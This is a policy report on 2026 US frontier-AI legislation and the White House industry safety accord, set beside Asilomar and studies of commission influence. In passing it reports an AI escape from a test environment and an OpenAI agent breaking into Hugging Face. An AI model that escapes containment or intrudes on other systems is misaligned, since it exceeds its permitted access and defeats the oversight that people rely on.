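In December 2025 Jeffries had set up a second AI body, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with only Democrats on it. Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina lead the commission. Lieu and Foushee had also been on the bipartisan task force.

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy released its *STATEMENT* (2026) on the same day as the draft. The commission thanked Obernolte and Trahan for their effort but said that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment." It added that many of the organizations it had consulted thought the draft, whose stated purpose was to start a dialogue, "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

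The statement did not name any provision that the commission disliked. Preemption is the most likely reason for the commission's opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it had already brought Trahan "significant pushback" before the release. She had also been negotiating separately from the body her party leader had chosen to work out the party's position, so her agreement with Obernolte committed nobody else. And in June of an election year, Democrats who expected to win the House had a reason to wait and write the bill themselves.

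The draft had few defenders elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. President Trump had signed an executive order days earlier that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary.

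*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so public opinion was not the obstacle. The survey result does not show whether people wanted Washington or the states to regulate it.

A trade of this kind is difficult because its two parts take effect at different times. State laws would lose their force as soon as the federal law took effect, but the federal protections would begin to work only after the center had hired staff, licensed auditors and received its money from the appropriations committees. Someone who trusted the administration to do all of this promptly might accept the trade. Few Democrats had that trust, and the cuts to federal cybersecurity agencies in 2025 gave them a recent example of how an administration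 can weaken an office that Congress created.

### The bill that followed

On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that dropped the draft's sections on jobs, education and research to concentrate on catastrophic risk. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin cited that week's escape from a test environment, and Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire." Peters said he had backed the June draft to get comments that would lead to a better bill, and that "that process worked."

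The table compares the two texts, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the later one.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
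| Who decides what goes in it | The developer | The developer, within minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official |
| Who must have an auditor judge whether it is adequate | The same large developers | Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Can the government stop a model? | No such power in the sponsors' summary | Yes, by emergency order |
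| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | All that target AI model development | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about frontier AI |
| For how long | Three years | No end date |

Critics of the June draft gained something on most of these points. The government would now set minimum requirements, and preemption would be narrower. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) expressly protects state laws on children's safety, states' own purchases of AI, and the use of AI by businesses and individuals. State attorneys general could sue companies that broke the federal rules, so the administration would not be the only enforcer, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put a state's case on hold.

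In exchange for covering fewer state laws, the ban became indefinite instead of lasting three years, and it includes the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The wording is also likely to be disputed in court. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the listed areas. The sponsors say in their summary that they are targeting the three existing laws, but a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new.

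The emergency power fills a gap that the Institute for Law & AI had criticized in its commentary on the June draft. The institute complained that officials had improvised a response to a frontier AI system, using legally doubtful powers and giving the company no due process. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison.

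This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction would protect companies from improvised orders. But if the president wanted to limit a model and the commerce secretary was reluctant, the president would have to replace the secretary or find another legal ground before acting.

The bill also sets a legal test for balancing safety and progress. An auditor must decide whether a very large developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

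This test gives an auditor a concrete question to answer, but it is easy to manipulate because nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risks. A company that expected its model to speed up the search for cancer drugs could claim an enormous benefit, which would make almost any risk look acceptable.

### The positions in late 2026

The changes did not attract new sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same six sponsors and no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

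By mid-September, according to Solender, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting their bill again after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about their companies' products. Lieu was promoting a separate bill, written with Nathaniel Moran, to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing before its six-week recess and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation." Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

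While the Senate Commerce Committee talks stalled, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their own 2025 bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the two senators wrote to their leaders. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department and bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part. It has no preemption clause.

Twenty organizations sent Senate leaders their own minimum terms on September 16, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, signed as an individual. The signers asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress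 should not trade away "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

The FRONTIER Act meets the letter's request for audits. It partly meets the request for government standards, since an official would set minimum requirements for each company's framework, but the company would still write the framework. It does the opposite of what the letter asks on state laws, because states could not add stricter rules on the subjects it covers.

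AI companies have taken different positions on state AI laws. In 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to give companies relief from state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That year Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium and proposed a federal transparency standard, which he said could then replace state laws. His proposal is close to the bargain in the FRONTIER Act.

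| Who | Federal safety rules | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the 2025 moratorium | None required in return | Most state AI laws, for ten years |
| OpenAI, in 2025 | Voluntary cooperation | State AI rules, for companies that cooperate |
| Anthropic's chief executive, in 2025 | A transparency standard | Acceptable once the standard exists |
| Obernolte, Trahan and their cosponsors | Published frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | State rules on the same subjects |
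| Hawley and Blumenthal | Mandatory federal testing | None in their bill |
| September coalition | Binding government standards and mandatory audits | None; states may go further |
| House Democratic commission | Stronger than the June draft, without details | Not stated |

Amodei and the sponsors have some terms in common. The coalition shares none with either, because it wants states to keep the power to add rules however strong the federal law is. A compromise with the state attorneys general is easier to imagine. They objected to a ban that came with no federal rules, and might think differently about one paired with federal rules they could help enforce.

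The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, and anyone who reintroduces it will face different committee chairs. The senior Democrats on its two committees have been Frank Pallone of New Jersey, on Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren of California, on Science. Both are ex officio co-chairs of the Democratic commission that turned down the June draft. The House safety caucus plans its own bills, and Lieu has privately asked Democratic leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI.

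## Rules agreed without a statute: Asilomar in 1975 and the White House accord of 2026

While AI bills were stalled in Congress in September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on safety commitments that needed no vote. Biologists had done something similar in February 1975, when they met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The federal government issued rules based on their advice 16 months later, and Congress never passed a law on the subject.

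### The pause and the conference

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simple way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria, which made such experiments feasible for many laboratories.

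Berg then led a National Academy of Sciences committee on the hazards. In a letter to *Science* in July 1974, he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed it. It was probably easy to keep because it covered only a few experiments, the scientists able to do them knew one another, and everyone expected a decision within months.

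About 140 people came to Asilomar, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed that the strength of the precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. They also relied on weakening the bacteria so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. This made the rules affordable, because a scientist with weakened bacteria would not need such an expensive building.

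On the last evening the lawyers warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits if someone fell ill. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next morning with only a few objections. The statement ended the pause for most experiments but kept it for the most dangerous, such as copying DNA from highly infectious organisms.

### How grants gave the rules force

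The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, EK2, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory.

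Scientists could work in a less secure laboratory if they used safer bacteria. To copy random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, the safest kind.

The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding. Each university had to set up a committee to check its experiments, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients abroad without his university's approval. The NIH cut off some of his funding.

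Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, though the NIH later invited them to comply voluntarily. Some cities wanted stronger protection. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop their riskier experiments while a board of residents studied the matter. The board let the work continue with extra safeguards, which the city made law in February 1977.

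### Why the federal bills failed

A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that no existing law clearly covered private research, and recommended a new one. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an independent commission to regulate the research and wanted to let states and cities set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, proposed leaving regulation to the health department and limiting local rules.

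Many scientists had been willing to accept a federal law if it protected them from a patchwork of local ones. Kennedy's bill offered no such protection, so they lobbied against it. The evidence was also changing. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous germ. Kennedy gave up his bill that September, and the remaining bills died in 1978.

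Lobbying and the dispute over preemption both hurt the bills, but the new evidence probably hurt them most. Nobody had fallen ill, the hazard looked smaller every month, and the NIH already had rules for most of the laboratories doing the work. If an accident had happened in a company laboratory in 1977, the gap in the guidelines would have been much harder to defend.

The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. Its scientists had put DNA from a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed federal review. The guidelines still apply at institutions that receive NIH money for this research, and the NIH can revise them without waiting for Congress. That flexibility was an advantage over a statute, since Congress might have passed a law based on the fears of 1977.

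### Who was missing at Asilomar

Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The activist group Science for the People had written to ask the conference to give laboratory workers, who faced the most immediate danger, a say in the decisions.

The organizers also narrowed the subject. David Baltimore, one of them, opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar's focus on laboratory hazards left out broader questions about what genetic engineering was for.

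A narrow agenda helped the group agree in less than four days, and a broader meeting might have agreed on nothing. But the agenda left out important subjects, including weapons. In those same years the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons program that would use genetic engineering. The Cambridge board's members learned enough in a few months to write workable rules, which weakens the claim that only specialists could handle the subject. Asilomar also lacked some of the specialists it needed. Most participants knew more about genes than about how diseases spread, and the Falmouth meeting lowered the estimate of the risk partly because it brought in people who understood how diseases spread.

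### Voluntary promises on AI before the accord

AI companies first made joint promises to the White House in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration, among other things, to have outsiders test major models before release and to protect their model weights. The promises were meant to last until regulation replaced them. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

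In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average company earned about half the points, and 11 earned none for protecting their model weights. A company could protect its weights without describing how, so the scores may understate compliance, but they do show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

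In October 2023 Biden went further and ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on his June 2026 order, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful."

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave agencies 30 or 60 days to strengthen the government's cyber defenses, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The consulting firm EY thought the order's most anticipated part was a voluntary process for developers of "covered frontier models." The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with powerful hacking abilities.

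The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) described a reported 30-day review during which a company would keep its model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. These restrictions could close a gap in most safety rules, which barely cover how companies use unreleased models themselves. But developers that publish their model weights were unsure whether they could take part, and some feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed.

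In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. Secrecy may have protected sensitive security methods, but it kept outside experts from finding mistakes in the framework and the public from learning what a completed review meant.

The reviews may also be less voluntary than they sound. The administration had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw models, and the Center for American Progress argues that after that, other companies could hardly feel free to refuse a review.

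### The accord of September 29

The accord came together in about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. The dinner was for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord's text himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

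Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 promises, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," and it runs to fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through its four "layers of controls and audits":

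1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of the controls.
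4. **A committee of independent board members.** It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents, which by then included one at Meta, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

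None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and none defines a risk so serious that the company must hold back a model. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the accord has auditors check only whether a company's safeguards are "operating as intended," not whether they are adequate, so a company with weak safeguards could pass if they worked as designed.

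Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump explained that the models are "very complex" and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If he is right, the outside auditors will also struggle to examine them.

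Some existing law still applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face legal risk. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Private lawsuits may matter more. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud law rather than the accord.

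Reactions differed mainly over what should come next. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but said it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks.

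Two signers, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord a start, and Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

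### The December deadlines

Trump soon created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

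The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, which agreed to the schedule below (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
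| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The schedule sets no date for an auditor to finish an audit. It also puts the hiring of auditors a month before the standards, so the auditors may have little to check against at first. The last item is the weakest, because each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to the White House as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

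None of the dates has arrived, so there is no record of compliance yet. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named its auditor and published its timetable, but they will not be able to tell whether an internal team has any power unless the company or the auditor reveals it.

### Comparing the two

| | Recombinant DNA | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 23 months from the call for a pause to federal rules | About a week from idea to signing, and nine more to set dates |
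| During the talks | Scientists paused the riskiest experiments | Companies kept developing models |
| Who wrote the rules | Scientists, then the NIH after public comment | Reportedly Meta's chief executive |
| Detail | Specific precautions for each kind of experiment | Four general duties |
| Who was absent | The public, laboratory workers, most disease specialists | Among the signers, Microsoft, Amazon and anyone outside the White House and the companies |
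| Penalty | Loss of federal grants | None announced |

The accord took much less time than the biologists' rules, but the biologists had less need for speed. They had stopped the work that worried them most, so they could spend nearly two years on the details. AI companies, by contrast, are releasing new models while they decide what their controls should be.

The biologists turned their expertise into rules that a university committee could apply to a particular experiment. The AI companies employ many of the people who know most about frontier models, but the accord contains almost none of that knowledge. The January standards could correct this if the companies write them in enough detail and publish them.

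Differences in funding explain much of the difference in enforcement. Most of the biologists depended on federal grants, so the NIH could punish a violation without a new law. AI companies get money from private investors and customers. The nearest equivalent would be to make compliance a condition of federal contracts, but like the NIH rules, this would not cover companies that take no federal money.

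The administration has strong powers over AI companies, as its export controls on Anthropic showed, but it has not tied those powers to the accord. The scientists knew which rules they had to follow and what they could lose. An AI company, by contrast, might satisfy all four layers and still be ordered to withdraw a model, or it might ignore them without consequence.

The NIH guidelines took the place of a federal law, which worked fairly well because the rules had force and the danger proved smaller than scientists had feared. The AI promises of 2023 prepared the way for a binding requirement, but it rested on an executive order, not an act of Congress, and lasted only 15 months.

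The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Its audits and internal controls resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, so companies that have already adopted them would have less reason to oppose a law requiring them. But for now the accord is a substitute for a law. Trump still opposes legislation, and after the White House meeting Speaker Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House AI task force.

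Congress was already deadlocked when Zuckerberg had his idea, but the accord may make the deadlock easier to accept, because opponents of a bill can now say that the companies are already hiring auditors. However, if the auditors find serious problems that the companies fail to fix, and Congress learns of it, they will have supplied the best argument for a statute.

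## What studies of many commissions show about adoption

The White House accord came less than three months after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Jordan Tama, the political scientist who advised the AI commission in 2019, studied national security commissions and found a similar pattern, with governments adopting more of their advice after a crisis. His study is the most detailed evidence on what makes commissions influential, but it is less convincing on whether they caused the reforms that followed.

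### Tama's 51 commissions

Tama (2011) examined all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006 in his book chapter *The Impact of National Security Commissions*. He counted only temporary advisory bodies that had at least one private citizen as a member and had to report within four years. This definition excludes the base-closing commissions, which had more than advisory power, and the Joint Inquiry into the September 11 attacks, whose members were all legislators.

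Tama measured commissions' influence in two ways. He checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). According to Holsti and colleagues, the median score was 2.95, just under the middle of the scale. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on assigning women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

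He expected three conditions to increase a commission's influence:

- **A crisis.** A "crisis commission" follows a disaster or scandal, which makes it costly for politicians to do nothing. An "agenda commission" starts without one, to advance a policy goal.
- **Creation by the executive branch.** The executive can appoint members faster than Congress can, and its appointees tend to be less divided.
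- **A narrow mandate.** Members find it easier to agree on a few related questions and to campaign for their answers.

Tama reports that his statistical tests supported his theory. According to a summary of the results by FDD (2025), the think tank that provides most of the money for the cyberspace commission's successor, commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis were the most successful, and the government carried out about half of their recommendations on average. Even a president who appoints a commission right after a disaster can therefore expect that much of its advice will not be carried out.

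Tama explains his results with the idea of a focal point, an option that stands out when people want to agree but prefer different things. After a disaster, most politicians want to act, but they may split their support among rival bills, none of which has enough votes. A unanimous report from prominent Republicans and Democrats draws attention to one proposal and makes it safer to support. Tama thinks this political credibility usually matters more than technical expertise. He also finds it ironic that commissions politicians create to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those they create to change policy.

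Tama's best example is the Robb-Silberman Commission. President Bush created it in February 2004, mainly to defuse political pressure over the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Its unanimous report in March 2005 made 74 proposals, including one to combine the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single national security service. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed the idea, but Bush endorsed it and the bureau had to reorganize. A senior FBI official told Tama that the reorganization happened because of the commission. This is unusually good evidence, since the bureau had resisted the change and had no obvious reason to credit the commission.

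Most commissions reach unanimity, so it is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Tama wrote in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous reports. That is at least 35 of the 51, and only 25 can have scored above the median for influence, so at least ten unanimous commissions had no more than median influence.

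### The intelligence reviews before September 11

Amy Zegart's results look much worse for commissions. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she traced what happened to the recommendations of 12 studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the September 11 attacks. The studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies.

| Result by September 11, 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
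|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even some of the successes were minor. Zegart notes in the book that several of the 35 successes only called for more study of a problem, and Zegart (2007) writes in the blog post *9/11* that most of them did.

Zegart's stricter standard, which counts only full implementation, explains little of the gap between her findings and Tama's. Including recommendations that were implemented partly or to an unknown extent raises the total to only about a fifth of all recommendations. The other 268 led to no action, so they would not have met Tama's standard either. The lack of a major crisis before most of these studies is a more persuasive explanation.

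Tama and Zegart also counted different things. Tama looked at each commission's main recommendations, while Zegart included every proposal about intelligence, however small. Only six of her 12 studies came from commissions, and those six produced 97 of the 340 recommendations. The other six studies came from think tanks, a House committee's staff, a White House review and the FBI's own strategic plan, so her 10 percent is not a success rate for commissions alone.

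Zegart's cutoff date also matters, because a panel that reported in early 2001 had only a few months to get its proposals adopted. The Hart-Rudman Commission's proposal for a homeland security agency had not been adopted by September 11, but Congress enacted a version of it about 22 months after the report, just within Tama's two-year limit.

### Light's 100 investigations

*Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (Light 2013) covers domestic policy as well as security. Light selected the 100 most significant investigations of executive branch failures between 1945 and 2012, by both congressional committees and commissions. He then searched the historical record for responses, such as new laws or executive orders, and rated each investigation's impact himself. He rated 16 as having a great deal of impact, 24 a fair amount, 31 some, and 29 little or none.

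On Light's list, 25 percent of commissions had a great deal of impact, compared with 13 percent of other investigators. But his figures imply that the list includes only about 26 commissions, so the 25 percent represents six or seven of them. If three of those had scored lower, the commissions' advantage would have disappeared.

Light found that an investigation's impact depended almost entirely on its "durability." Of the investigations with high durability, 43 percent had a great deal of impact, compared with none of those with low durability. This result is less informative than it appears, because Light describes durability partly as keeping the findings alive until there is a way to implement them, which is already close to having an impact.

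Light's results differ from Tama's on two of the three conditions. He found that investigations led by Congress had more impact than those led by presidents, though he cautions that this may be only because Congress had more chances. An urgent event was not among the characteristics that directly predicted impact. However, every investigation on his list concerned some kind of government failure, so his sample contains few bodies like the agenda commissions that did poorly in Tama's study.

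Tama and Light can also judge similar events very differently. Tama credits the Long Commission, which investigated the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut, with hastening the withdrawal of American troops from Lebanon, but Light put the Beirut investigation in his lowest category. Light rated each investigation by its main investigator, so he may have been rating a different inquiry. Even so, the contrast shows how much these ratings depend on what the scholar decides to count.

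Light found that investigations were at least as likely to have a great deal of impact under divided government (18 percent) as under unified government (14 percent). That is encouraging for a commission created in 2027, when Democrats will control Congress and a Republican will be president.

### Whether commissions persuade the public

Tama argues that a unanimous report sends a signal to the public as well as to politicians. Miller and Reeves (2017) used four survey experiments to test whether presidential commissions make policies more popular in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*.

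One experiment, which the researchers describe in The Conversation, concerned a policy encouraging independent investigations when police kill civilians. They randomly divided participants into four groups, which read that the policy came from:

1. the federal government
2. President Obama
3. Obama, on the recommendation of his task force on policing
4. Obama, on the task force's recommendation, with a description of its leaders' expertise.

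People who read about the task force were no more likely to approve of Obama's handling of the issue than those who read that he had acted alone. The two groups were also about equally confident that the investigations would be fair. The other three experiments supported the same conclusion.

All four experiments involved Obama, about whom most Americans already had firm opinions, and none concerned an issue as prominent as terrorism. The policing experiment emphasized the leaders' expertise rather than agreement between the parties, and Tama also considers expertise a weak source of influence. The experiments cast doubt on the idea that a commission's name wins over the public, but they did not test whether a bipartisan report persuades members of Congress.

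They also suggest another explanation for the 9/11 Commission's success. Tama says strong public support overcame early opposition to its proposals from Bush and the leaders of the intelligence committees. That support may have come mainly from the attacks and the victims' families, not from a commission having made the proposals.

### Did the commission cause the reform?

Tama's data set contains only commissions. It can show that crisis commissions did better than agenda commissions, but not how much reform a crisis would have produced without one. To estimate that, he would also need data on crises in which nobody appointed a commission. Congress can act after a crisis without one. Tama lists three major counterterrorism laws that followed the September 11 attacks and credits commissions with two of them, but not with the Patriot Act of 2001, which passed within weeks of the attacks.

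The advantage of executive commissions has a similar problem, because officials choose when to appoint them. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile, argues that governments use expert commissions to manage blame but avoid appointing them when giving experts authority seems too risky. American officials also sometimes appoint a commission to support a policy they already want. Glenn Hastedt, a reviewer in the discussion by Holsti and colleagues, notes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored the Long Commission to advance reforms he preferred. Such a commission may help an official win an argument, but its high adoption rate partly reflects what the official had already decided.

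In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, a later article based on a data set he extended to January 2009, Tama himself describes commissions as a way for presidents to assert power over agencies. Robb-Silberman fits that description because Bush used its report to overrule the FBI. A president has much less power to order private companies to reorganize.

Narrow commissions may get more of their recommendations adopted because they often ask for less. A panel on embassy security can recommend stronger walls and a larger budget, which threaten few people, while a panel on the whole intelligence system will probably have to ask someone to give up power.

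The interview scores are also open to doubt, because many of the people Tama interviewed had worked on the commissions and had reason to think well of them. He replies that he also interviewed officials responsible for the issues, who could see quiet changes that an outsider would miss. But he conducted between two and 20 interviews per commission, with a median of six, so one enthusiastic former member could raise a score considerably.

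Loch Johnson points to the Bremer Commission on terrorism, which scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the year and a half after its report. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which Johnson worked for and considers more influential, scored 2.78. Johnson has a stake in the comparison, but Bremer's score is still hard to explain. Hindsight may have raised it, because Tama conducted many of his interviews in 2007 or later, when a warning about terrorism issued in 2000 looked far more important than it had at the time.

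Crediting a commission with a particular law is also difficult because, as Tama accepts, other people had already proposed most of what commissions recommend. The Congressional Research Service compared the 9/11 Commission's recommendations with those of four earlier inquiries, each of which could be given some of the credit. Philip Zelikow, who directed the commission's staff, also saw the 2004 intelligence law as part of a longer process. He wrote in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) that large organizational change in the United States happens "in evolutions, not revolutions."

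Close wording and officials' reactions are better evidence of a commission's influence than a simple match between a recommendation and a later law. If a statute closely follows a commission's draft, the commission probably supplied the wording, as the AI commission did for parts of the 2021 defense act, but Congress might have passed something similar anyway. The evidence is stronger when officials change their position after a report or admit that it forced them to act, as the FBI official did.

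Counts of adopted recommendations can also mislead. Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) reported that the government had adopted 80 percent of that commission's original 82 recommendations. In 2024, the commission's reviewers had rated only 47.6 percent as implemented. The higher figure appears to include another 31.7 percent that they rated as "nearing implementation," a category that includes bills Congress has not yet passed.

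### Evidence from domestic policy

Tama thinks his theory applies to every policy area, but he tested it only on national security. Reforms in that area usually target government agencies, and the public seldom feels the effects directly. An AI commission that recommended rules for private companies would face opponents who can lobby, sue and move their work abroad.

Fewer studies cover commissions on other subjects. Tama's book cites a 1975 study in which Thomas Wolanin found that the government acted on at least one important recommendation from roughly half of 99 commissions. That is a low standard, since a commission could meet it with one success out of 50 proposals. In a 1986 study of eight commissions on social policy, David Filtner concluded that they could educate the public and make new ideas respectable, though neither means that the ideas were enacted.

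Researchers studied three Australian royal commissions (formal public inquiries) that had led to major policy changes. According to Monash Lens' *How royal commissions can have more influence and deliver value outcomes to society* (2020), all three framed the problem as a compelling story, mobilized groups that could campaign for change, and wrote recommendations that governments could carry out. Because the researchers did not compare them with similar inquiries that failed, they could not tell whether these strategies explained the commissions' success.

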